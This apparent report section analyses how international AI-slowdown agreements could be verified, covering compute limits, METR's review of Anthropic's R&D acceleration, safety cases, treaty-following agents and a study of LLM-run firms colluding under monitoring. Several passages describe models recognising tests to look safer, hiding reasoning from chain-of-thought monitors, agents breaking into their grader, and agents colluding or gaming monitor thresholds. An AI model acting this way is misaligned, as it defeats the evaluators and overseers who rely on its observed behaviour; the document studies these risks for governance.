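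Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of six checks has a 30% chance of detecting a secret project and a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is none. If the checks are independent, at least one will detect a real project 88% of the time, but at least one will also raise an alarm about an innocent country 26% of the time. A government that initially saw a 10% chance of cheating would raise its estimate only to 27% after such an alarm. If it waited until two checks agreed, its estimate would rise to 66% and false alarms would fall to 3%, but it would detect only 58% of real projects. All these figures would be worse if several checks shared a flaw.

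Rival governments would also want their own engineers to build these devices and try to defeat them before relying on them. This takes time the governments may not have once they want an agreement.

### Why computing limits catch less than they did

Legislators use computing power as a threshold for deciding which models a law covers. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation.

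That threshold already misses important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote that most recent gains in capability came from algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

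Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect his company more than most, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. Anthropic supplies the training figures, and hardware checks like those described above would let a rival confirm them.

Lowering the threshold helps for a while. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith uses, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the same drop would take about 13 months. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of nearly three each year, or eight at the faster pace. Each reduction also extends the rules to smaller sites. Ten thousand chips can complete a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, and the building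 that houses them would draw 15 megawatts, too little to stand out.

Inspectors who enforce a limit on the size of training runs can also miss a sudden change in how fast a company improves its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR is confident the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. An inspector who tracked only the size of the company's training runs would have had no warning that its pace had roughly doubled.

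Limits on a developer's total computing power should hold up better, since researchers also need chips to run experiments and the AI agents that help them. McCandlish says computing power remains an important foundation of AI research, though he wants regulators to look at models' actual abilities and the speed of research too. But a large developer also needs many chips to serve its customers. To enforce a limit on research, inspectors would have to distinguish those chips from the ones used to develop the next model, which is harder than counting chips.

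### Measuring capability directly

An agreement could instead limit what models are able to do, as measured by a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. But a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. An agreement that had relied on MMLU in 2020 would now be unable to distinguish between leading models.

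In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes a measure that should last longer, recommending that developers compare how well their models predict text the models have not seen. Pretraining teaches a model to guess the next token (a word or part of a word), and the pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

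GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures. OpenAI gave up some secrecy to publish its figures, and on 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing the loss curves for successive Claude models.

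Kaplan objected to using the measure alone, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
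| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The same mismatch between loss and capability appears on a smaller scale in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that developers can manipulate any measure that becomes a target, and that a limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with a flawed grader can train a model to chase scores, as experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggest. The limit could therefore make models less aligned even if their pretraining loss stayed within bounds.

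Pachocki acknowledges the gap that reinforcement learning creates. He also notes that developers train on different data and test on different text, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. He still finds the measure highly useful. He quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who considers it a much better guide than computing power alone because more efficient use of chips seems to explain much of the acceleration. Inspectors could compare rivals by measuring each model's loss per character on the same secret text. They would have to keep replacing the text, since a developer that obtained it could train on it.

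Kaplan wants to combine several checks: benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a waiting period before the company uses a new model to build the next one. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these than just one, but negotiators would have to decide what happens when the checks give conflicting results.

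### What Anthropic measures about itself

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading developers publish three kinds of figures about their own work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the company's first results:

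- Since August, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development, and it has had some part in more than 90%.
- More than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on the company's internal platform. Monitoring systems blocked one decision in every 47,000, out of more than a billion.
- In the week of 13 to 20 July, 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work.

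These figures measure what an agreement on pace would need to limit, but each depends on the company's own definitions, such as when Claude "leads" a piece of work and which experiments count as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions better could count as either safety or capability work. If a tenth of all research computing went to such ambiguous work, the company could report spending 6% or 16% on safety without stating anything false.

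A company could also easily choose a week that makes it look good. If an agreement set a minimum of 20% for safety and inspectors looked at one announced week a year, a company could comply for that week and ignore the rule for the other 51. Unannounced checks or continuous records would prevent this.

The share of blocked decisions also depends on the monitor, which makes it a weak way to compare agents. Suppose the agents at two companies attempt something harmful once in 40,000 decisions. One company's monitor catches 80% of these attempts and reports one block in 50,000 decisions. The other's catches 10% and reports one in 400,000, so its agents look eight times safer. To compare the two, inspectors would have to plant harmful actions and see how many each monitor caught. Monitors do need this kind of testing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies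 AI safety, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR has not confirmed this.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of a company's pace so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and surveys. They also met frequently with two of the company's specialists in measuring AI R&D acceleration, according to METR's account, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it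 free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, where Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

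METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. METR notes that the acceleration could be greater if automation is closer than it seems, or smaller if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or other causes mattered more. Its estimate could also be wrong because the benchmarks are nearing their ceilings and success on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

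The width of that range matters as much for an agreement as the central estimate. If Anthropic had promised not to exceed its historical pace, METR's evidence would show fairly clearly that it had broken the promise, since every version of the analysis gives a figure above 1. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times that pace, it could cite the lower end of the range to deny a breach. Agreements that allow some acceleration therefore need more precise measurement than agreements that allow none.

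Outsiders know how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed only because an outside reader saw the private version of its August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development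 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions, what they covered in general terms, and whether its findings depended on them. It wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster.

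McCandlish's argument is reasonable, and it would apply more strongly between hostile governments. The usual answer is to let outside inspectors see one side's secrets and tell the other side only their verdict. The other side then has to trust the inspectors, but not completely. Suppose a country thinks its rival is equally likely to be holding back or rushing, and that the inspectors' verdict is right 80% of the time. A verdict that the rival is holding back raises the country's confidence to 80%, well above the 57% it needs in the stag hunt. If it thinks the inspectors are right only 55% of the time, the same verdict raises its confidence to 55%, which is too low to change its decision.

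Several details of METR's assessment affect that trust. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future because it is willing to criticise redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question, so the 6% figure is still only the company's own claim. An agreement would have to give inspectors a right to the data they need, because a company that invites inspectors can later limit what they check.

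### Whether a system is safe

Computing power and benchmark scores show how much a developer could do, but the parties to an agreement will often also need to know whether its models are safe. Evaluators first try to get a model to do something dangerous, or place it in situations where it could deceive its users or escape its restrictions, and record what it does. The developer then presents the results and its other precautions in a safety case, which a regulator or rival can examine.

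Outside review can expose a weak argument even if the reviewers do no tests of their own. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before the later stage the argument focused on. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Reviewers who accept some arguments and reject others are more useful to a rival than reviewers who approve everything.

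METR has also assessed several competitors at the same time, in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, which examined the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might act on their own against their developers. The companies removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions, except in places that the report marks. They may find it easier to be open about how their agents might misbehave than about what makes their research faster. If so, an agreement on safety practices could rest on published evidence more often than an agreement on pace.

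Embedded evaluators would stay at a company and could see developments that a review lasting a few weeks would miss. Anthropic plans to admit people from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and follow its published measurements. McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan but says it illustrates why such evaluators are useful.

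Evaluators who see a company's ordinary work can notice an undeclared training run or a test that staff quietly repeated until the model passed. But the company can also charm them, recruit them or overwhelm them with material. Using evaluators from several organisations helps, because the company would have to influence all of them. A rule that makes evaluators wait before taking jobs at the company would help more.

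### When the system recognises the test

Even with complete access to a model, evaluators can be misled, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system does something harmful in 4% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, evaluators observe harm in 3% of them. If it recognises nine tenths, they observe harm in 0.4%. An agreement that allowed at most 1% would reject the system in the first case and approve it in the second, although it would be equally dangerous in use.

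Developers can't easily rule out that a model scores well because it recognizes the test. According to IT之家's report of Kaplan's post, Anthropic's recent system cards (the documents developers publish about a new model) show that automated misalignment scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower is better, but Kaplan cautions that larger models are also more aware of being evaluated. The fall could reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests or both. Pachocki expects the next generation of models to be more aware of both tests and their own training, and current forms of alignment audit to become less reliable.

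Evaluators might look for signs of bad intent by reading a model's reasoning. Today's models often work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, and monitors check these steps for such signs. Kaplan acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when asked. He still thinks monitors can track particular kinds of misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitoring models more capable as the models they watch improve.

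A party that trains its model to look good in the agreed tests may unintentionally produce one that recognises them. Its rival would see a passing score and have nobody to accuse of cheating. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to spoil, because the model has to behave well even when it detects no test, but this evidence comes only after the developer has deployed the system, at least internally.

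Interpretability, if it works, could help rivals detect models that behave differently when they are being tested. Researchers who could reliably find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to "this is a test" could suppress it and see whether the model's behavior changes. They could also check whether the model's stated reasons match the computation that produced its answer. Rivals would need to trust these methods across models with different designs, and to use them without learning how the other side's model works. Both requirements pose research problems that diplomats can't solve by drafting an agreement.

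Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He doubts that alignment and monitoring will improve fast enough to allow pretraining to accelerate as much as AI may make possible. If developers never reach the milestone, they will have to stay at the limit indefinitely or pass it without the safeguard they agreed on.

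Negotiators can write enforceable clauses about things that inspectors can observe, including chips, training records, waiting periods, evaluator access and prompt incident reports. They can also forbid systems from deceiving their operators, but no inspector can yet confirm that a rival has complied with that rule.

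## AI systems that keep or enforce agreements

Inspectors would have less to check if a rival's AI systems refused to break the agreement. A government that wants to violate a treaty in secret needs someone to do the work. If AI agents did most of that work, and the government had built them to refuse treaty violations, it would have limited its own ability to cheat. An AI system can therefore be a commitment device if its owner can lock in its behavior and outsiders can inspect it.

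The idea is older than today's AI. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose the two fishing crews install autopilots and publish the code. Each autopilot stays in port if the other boat runs the same program, and goes out otherwise. If one crew instead installed a program that always goes out, the other boat would go out too, and both crews would be worse off than if they had stayed in port. The crews can therefore cooperate without a deposit or a harbour master.

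For an AI system to bind its owner like this, three conditions have to hold:

- The system does what its specification says.
- Other parties can confirm that it does.
- Nobody can quietly replace or retrain it.

Anyone can read a short autopilot program and see what it will do. Nobody can read a modern AI model's behavior off its weights in the same way, so getting the model to keep an agreement is the alignment problem. Showing others that it will do so depends on tests and interpretability, and a model that recognises tests can undermine the tests. Inspectors also have to know which model is running on which chips. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that even if developers train a commitment into an agent's weights, the user can get around it by shutting the agent down.

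Doubts about these conditions compound. Suppose a country is 80% sure that its rival's agents would obey a treaty, and 70% sure that the agents it inspected are the ones still running. It is then only 56% sure that the agents will restrain the rival, just short of the 57% confidence it needed in the stag hunt.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, contracts, hardware and a trusted central authority as other possible commitment devices. Reputation works poorly for AI agents because an owner can start and end copies at will, and a copy that will soon be shut down has no reputation to protect. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) therefore treats promises between such agents as non-binding, and develops contracts that the agents negotiate themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that agents running AI companies could agree not to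 build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as the others did the same.

### Agents that obey laws and treaties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to refuse illegal actions. Within that limit, the agents would be loyal to whoever they work for. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. Much then depends on the consciences of the people who carry out orders, and an AI agent may not have a conscience.

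O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues argue that AI agents may not obey the law by default, because developers can't reliably align an agent with its owner's intentions, and an aligned agent would still break the law if its owner wanted it to. In May 2026, they still called reliable alignment an unsolved problem (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend the proposal to states. They describe agents that carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for provisions that its goal or plan might violate. It would work out the plausible readings of each and, if the text were unclear, consult other sources or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and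 refuse if the chance were too high.

This could ease a familiar problem in arms control, where inspections intrusive enough to prove compliance also expose secrets. Inspectors would need to establish only which agents a government was running and that those agents would refuse to break the agreement, rather than watch everything the agents did. Both are hard to establish.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also argue that ordinary agents will make treaties harder to keep. An agent without scruples would carry out orders that many officials would resist, and would be less likely to tell a journalist. It might even break a treaty unprompted because it judged that this would help its government, and other countries would assume that someone had ordered it. In the earlier example, there was a 78% chance that at least one of the 300 people on a secret project would report it within a year. If agents replaced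 270 of them, the chance would fall to 14%. Experiments they cite found that people were more willing to induce cheating when they delegated a task to a machine, and that machines complied with such requests far more often than people did.

### What their authors admit is missing

AI systems are becoming good enough at legal reasoning for the proposal to be worth discussing. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. The entries scored from average to superior, with a few close to perfect, but the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

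A good legal answer from an AI system doesn't show that the system reached it properly. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states do and what they believe they are bound to do. The models described this method correctly and gave plausible answers. When the researchers pressed them, they found that the models had instead done a general literature search, which included unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits.

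Treaties often leave room for argument, so an AI agent told to follow one may have to rely on its own reasoning about what the treaty requires. Training on people's feedback can teach a model to tell its users what they want to hear, so a government's agents might favor readings that suit the government. Two countries' agents could then sincerely follow the same treaty and each conclude that the other side was cheating. A very capable agent might also justify a violation so skilfully that no human lawyer could find the flaw. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a "technical gap" in this reliance on the agent's own reasoning.

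Even unbiased agents would need strict limits on legal risk because they act so often. Suppose an agent may take any action with less than a 5% chance of breaching the treaty. If it takes 1,000 actions that each have a 4% chance, it will breach the treaty about 40 times while following its instructions. An agent that halved its risk estimates to please its government would also allow actions with a true risk of almost 10%.

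Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties might not need to understand how the agents reason, and could instead test them on many cases until both sides accepted the answers, much as people assess a judge by the consistency of her rulings. This is reasonable if the agents behave the same way outside the tests. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that current training can leave a model that complies only while it believes someone is evaluating it, and that hostile outsiders can hijack agents with malicious instructions. They consider today's agents too brittle for the scheme and propose it for future ones.

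The legal difficulties are easier to solve. One is deciding who is responsible for an agent's acts. If an agent is not a legal person, and international law doesn't attribute its acts to the state that uses it, it could do what a treaty forbids without anyone having legally broken the treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on agents without granting them the rights of persons, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, treats as their central innovation. Maas and Olasunkanmi would keep the duties with states and hold each state responsible for what its agents do. Negotiators would also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it named only the defence ministry's agents, a government could give the forbidden task to another ministry or a contractor.

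Deciding how strictly agents should obey the law is harder. Legislators write many rules that they don't expect to be enforced every time, and those rules could become oppressive if agents always obeyed them to the letter. When a law is unclear, an agent could act on its prediction of what a court would decide, but that prediction would have to ignore the agent's own ability to bribe the judge. One judge's ruling might also change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, which would give that judge great power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

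### A jointly built enforcer

Each government would still control its own treaty-following agents, so either could go back to using agents that would break the treaty on its orders. Two governments could prevent this by building a single system together and letting it control the computing power of both.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how an agreement enforced by AI could go wrong. In the ending where the race continues, the leading American and Chinese systems negotiate a settlement and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as the settlement's guardian. But both original systems are secretly misaligned and design Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, and humanity goes extinct. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that such an arrangement depends on the alignment of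 the systems that design the guardian.

Building the enforcer jointly protects each country against sabotage by the other. If each country's engineers had an independent 80% chance of finding a back door planted by someone else, together they would find it 96% of the time. But misalignment can arise without either side planting it, and if both teams use the same tests and the system can recognise them, the second team adds almost nothing. In the scenario, each government also relies on an AI system to do the work, and both systems have goals that favour leaving the fault in place.

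In the example of the two countries, an enforcer that guarantees restraint but might be misaligned and kill everyone is better than racing only if that risk is below about 11%. This is because, after the alignment research, a race was worth 0.56 to each country and mutual restraint 0.63. If the countries built the enforcer as hastily as they would have built their own systems, its risk would be 20%, and restraint under it would be worth only 0.50. Before the research, when a race was worth 0.33, the countries could have accepted a risk of up to 48%. But a hastily built enforcer would then have carried a 50% risk, making it slightly worse than racing.

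An enforcer therefore helps only if the countries can build it much more safely than the systems it replaces. They might do this by making it less capable, for example by giving it no power except to switch off chips that break the agreed rules. It would still have to withstand the most capable system that either side could run in secret.

Making an enforcer binding also conflicts with keeping it correctable. The harder it is to switch off, the more each country can trust it to restrain the other, and the worse the consequences if it is faulty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns more generally that AI commitments can remove any chance to reconsider in a crisis and make extortion easier. A shutdown mechanism that needs both governments' keys would partly resolve this, because they could end the agreement together but neither could leave it unilaterally. The mechanism would fail if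 the system could prevent them from using it, or if one government gained from the fault and refused to use its key.

### Helping people reach agreement

AI can also support agreements without enforcing them. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, an essay on an online forum, argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it anyway, the cause will probably be bad reasoning, failed cooperation or loss of control over their institutions. Better forecasting, negotiation and monitoring might make civilisation competent enough to avoid most disasters of its own making. The essay suggests that this may deserve higher priority than technical alignment, since a sufficiently competent society could delay building dangerous systems for as long as it needed.

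In the two-country example, a country preferred to rush once it put the risk of a hasty launch below 37%. Suppose one country puts it at 50% and the other at 20%. The second will rush, whatever the first promises. If both trusted a forecasting system that put the risk at 45%, the second country would have a reason to hold back, provided it expected the first to do the same. But if the second country asked its own adviser, and the adviser had learned to flatter, the adviser would agree that 20% was about right. Commenters on the essay called flattery perhaps the biggest barrier to using AI models as advisers, and one doubted that anyone could build an AI negotiator that others could see was not favoring its developer.

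These uses need less alignment than enforcement does. People still make the decisions, so they can check an AI adviser's forecasts against what happens, consult a competing system or ignore the advice. A bad adviser can still lead a government into a disastrous mistake, but the government can stop using it.

The more serious doubt is whether better tools would produce better cooperation. One commenter observed that someone told about the internet in 1980 would have expected it to transform collective decision-making, but it has done much less. Another feared ending up with a few well-coordinated factions, hostile to one another and each wrong about something important. The essay predicts that current models will by default make things both better and worse, but argues that AI is a more favorable case than the internet, because the heads of AI companies worry about extinction more than the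 heads of social media companies worried about harm, and because the tools need to reach only a fairly small number of decision-makers. It also acknowledges that forecasts can't settle differences in values. Someone with a dying relative, for example, may prefer to gamble on fast medical progress.

The author also grants that the approach fails if AI capabilities take off very quickly, because the tools have to be good, cheap and widely used before dangerous systems arrive.

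### Restraining agents whose goals are unknown

Institutions might restrain AI agents, rather than use AI to restrain people. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that training can't guarantee which goals an agent acquires, and that even agents that behave well alone may collude. They propose governing agents from outside, as societies govern people, with public rules, monitoring and penalties that give agents an incentive to behave well.

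Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, using a simulated Cournot market, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Language models ran two firms that could both make two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply. The models were told to maximise profit and could not talk to each other.

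The firms could still collude by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. Under the cost and demand figures from the earlier study that the experiment replicates, two competing firms would each earn about 1,444 a round, at prices of about 63. If they divided the market, each would earn 1,800 at a price of 70, and customers would buy less.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their written instructions banned collusion. In the third, a simple program checked each firm's output for signs of collusion, such as specialisation, and another program applied penalties. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and ended with a temporary suspension from the market. Firms could earn relief by competing again, and they received a public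 notice of their standing every round.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban alone made little difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it. Monitoring and penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings of three small models from 2025, including pairs from different companies. But the firms kept breaking the rules, so the program had to keep enforcing them. Across the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took some action in 81 runs.

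### Would it hold against a system that can defeat the monitor?

The result is partly built into the design, because the program penalised firms for specialising and the researchers measured collusion by specialisation and market concentration. The notices also advised firms to make both products, so firms could satisfy the measure while continuing to collude. If each firm made 30 units of both products, the price would stay at 70 under the same cost and demand figures, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than it would earn by competing. Yet the collusion score would be zero. The monitor might have caught this, because it also looked for outputs that stayed suspiciously similar. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

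A more capable agent could also make detection less likely. Dividing the market gains a firm about 356 a round. If each round is considered separately, a fine of 35% of the firm's profit, or 630, deters this only when the firm expects detection at least 56% of the time. If the firm can reduce the chance of detection below about 20%, even losing the whole round's profit would not deter it. The simulated firms could do little to reduce that chance, because they could only choose quantities in the market. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could act on other computers, and they tried to break into the program that graded them.

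The researchers had also told the models to maximise profit, so they knew that fines would work against that goal. An institution dealing with agents whose inner goals are unknown can't be sure what would deter them. Suspension is more dependable because an agent without access can do no harm, whatever its goals, but this assumes that someone catches it in time and that it can't get back in.

The experiments are still good evidence about ordinary commercial agents, which have roughly the goals their owners give them and cannot tamper with the regulator. For those agents, enforced rules worked much better than written instructions. The experiments provide little evidence about systems capable of deceiving their overseers, the kind that most worries Pierucci and colleagues.

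### Why some alignment has to come first

The market monitor did not need to be aligned because it was a short program that anyone could check, and the agents it watched were weak. A monitor for more capable agents would have to interpret their behavior and anticipate their tricks, so it would probably be an advanced AI system itself. Its owners would then have to know that it was not cooperating with the agents it watched. Treaty-following agents and joint enforcers have this problem from the start. Governments might want them because they can't trust one another's AI systems, but these agents and enforcers are also AI systems that governments would need to trust before using.

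How much this matters depends on what happens when the system fails. Suppose, in the formula for finding an alignment method in time, that research succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year. The chance of success is then 26% with one year available and 59% with three. If treaty-following agents had an even chance of holding a slowdown together for the two extra years, and their failure only ended it early, the overall chance would be about 43%. Failure could do more harm if one country had relied on the agents and fallen behind. An enforcer that nobody could remove would be fatal if misaligned, so it would need at least a 44% chance of being aligned to match the odds without a slowdown. With an 80% chance of being aligned, the overall chance of success would be 47%.

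Early success in alignment can therefore give researchers time to make further progress. If developers aligned agents about as capable as a competent official, and inspectors confirmed this, those agents could keep promises about work that officials do now, such as declaring training runs or licensing chip exports, while researchers worked on stronger systems. But governments couldn't rely on these agents to police a much more capable system, and they would have no agents to rely on if the early alignment work had failed.

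## Designs for an international slowdown

Until governments can trust an AI system to police an agreement, they need an agreement that people can police. Three recent proposals describe what an agreement between the United States, China and other countries might contain.

The strictest design is a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades.

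Plan A, from July 2026, would let AI keep improving under a limit that both countries share. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power more widely. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and presents it as a story. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they plausibly would and cheat when it benefits them. The story can therefore help readers judge whether the deal would work, but it isn't evidence that anyone would sign it.

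Amodei's September essay offers a ladder of possible agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists them from the most feasible to the hardest:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or letting users do so.
2. Tests of every model before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
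3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. "Full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Amodei's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The US and China, then nearly every other country | The US and China, with other countries close to observers | Democracies first, then rivals such as China |
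| What they limit | The size of training runs, and research on algorithms | What AI systems can do | From weapons work up to the overall pace |
| How they check | Chip tracking, inspectors, spies, interviews with researchers | Audited data centres and published research | Tests before release, and evaluators inside companies |
| Who does alignment research | Mainly people | Mainly AI systems in guarded data centres | Companies, in the time gained |
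| How it ends | When alignment has a long record of success | A handover to aligned systems around 2040 | Varies by level |
| What happens after a breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Each side can destroy the other's data centres | Varies by level |

### What each country would give up

MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took roughly four and five times the upper limit. People could keep using these and other existing models.

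Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips in a monitored building. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second and works 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, 16 of them would take 18 days for a run of 10^22 operations and almost five years for one of 10^24. A group small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hardly break the main limit.

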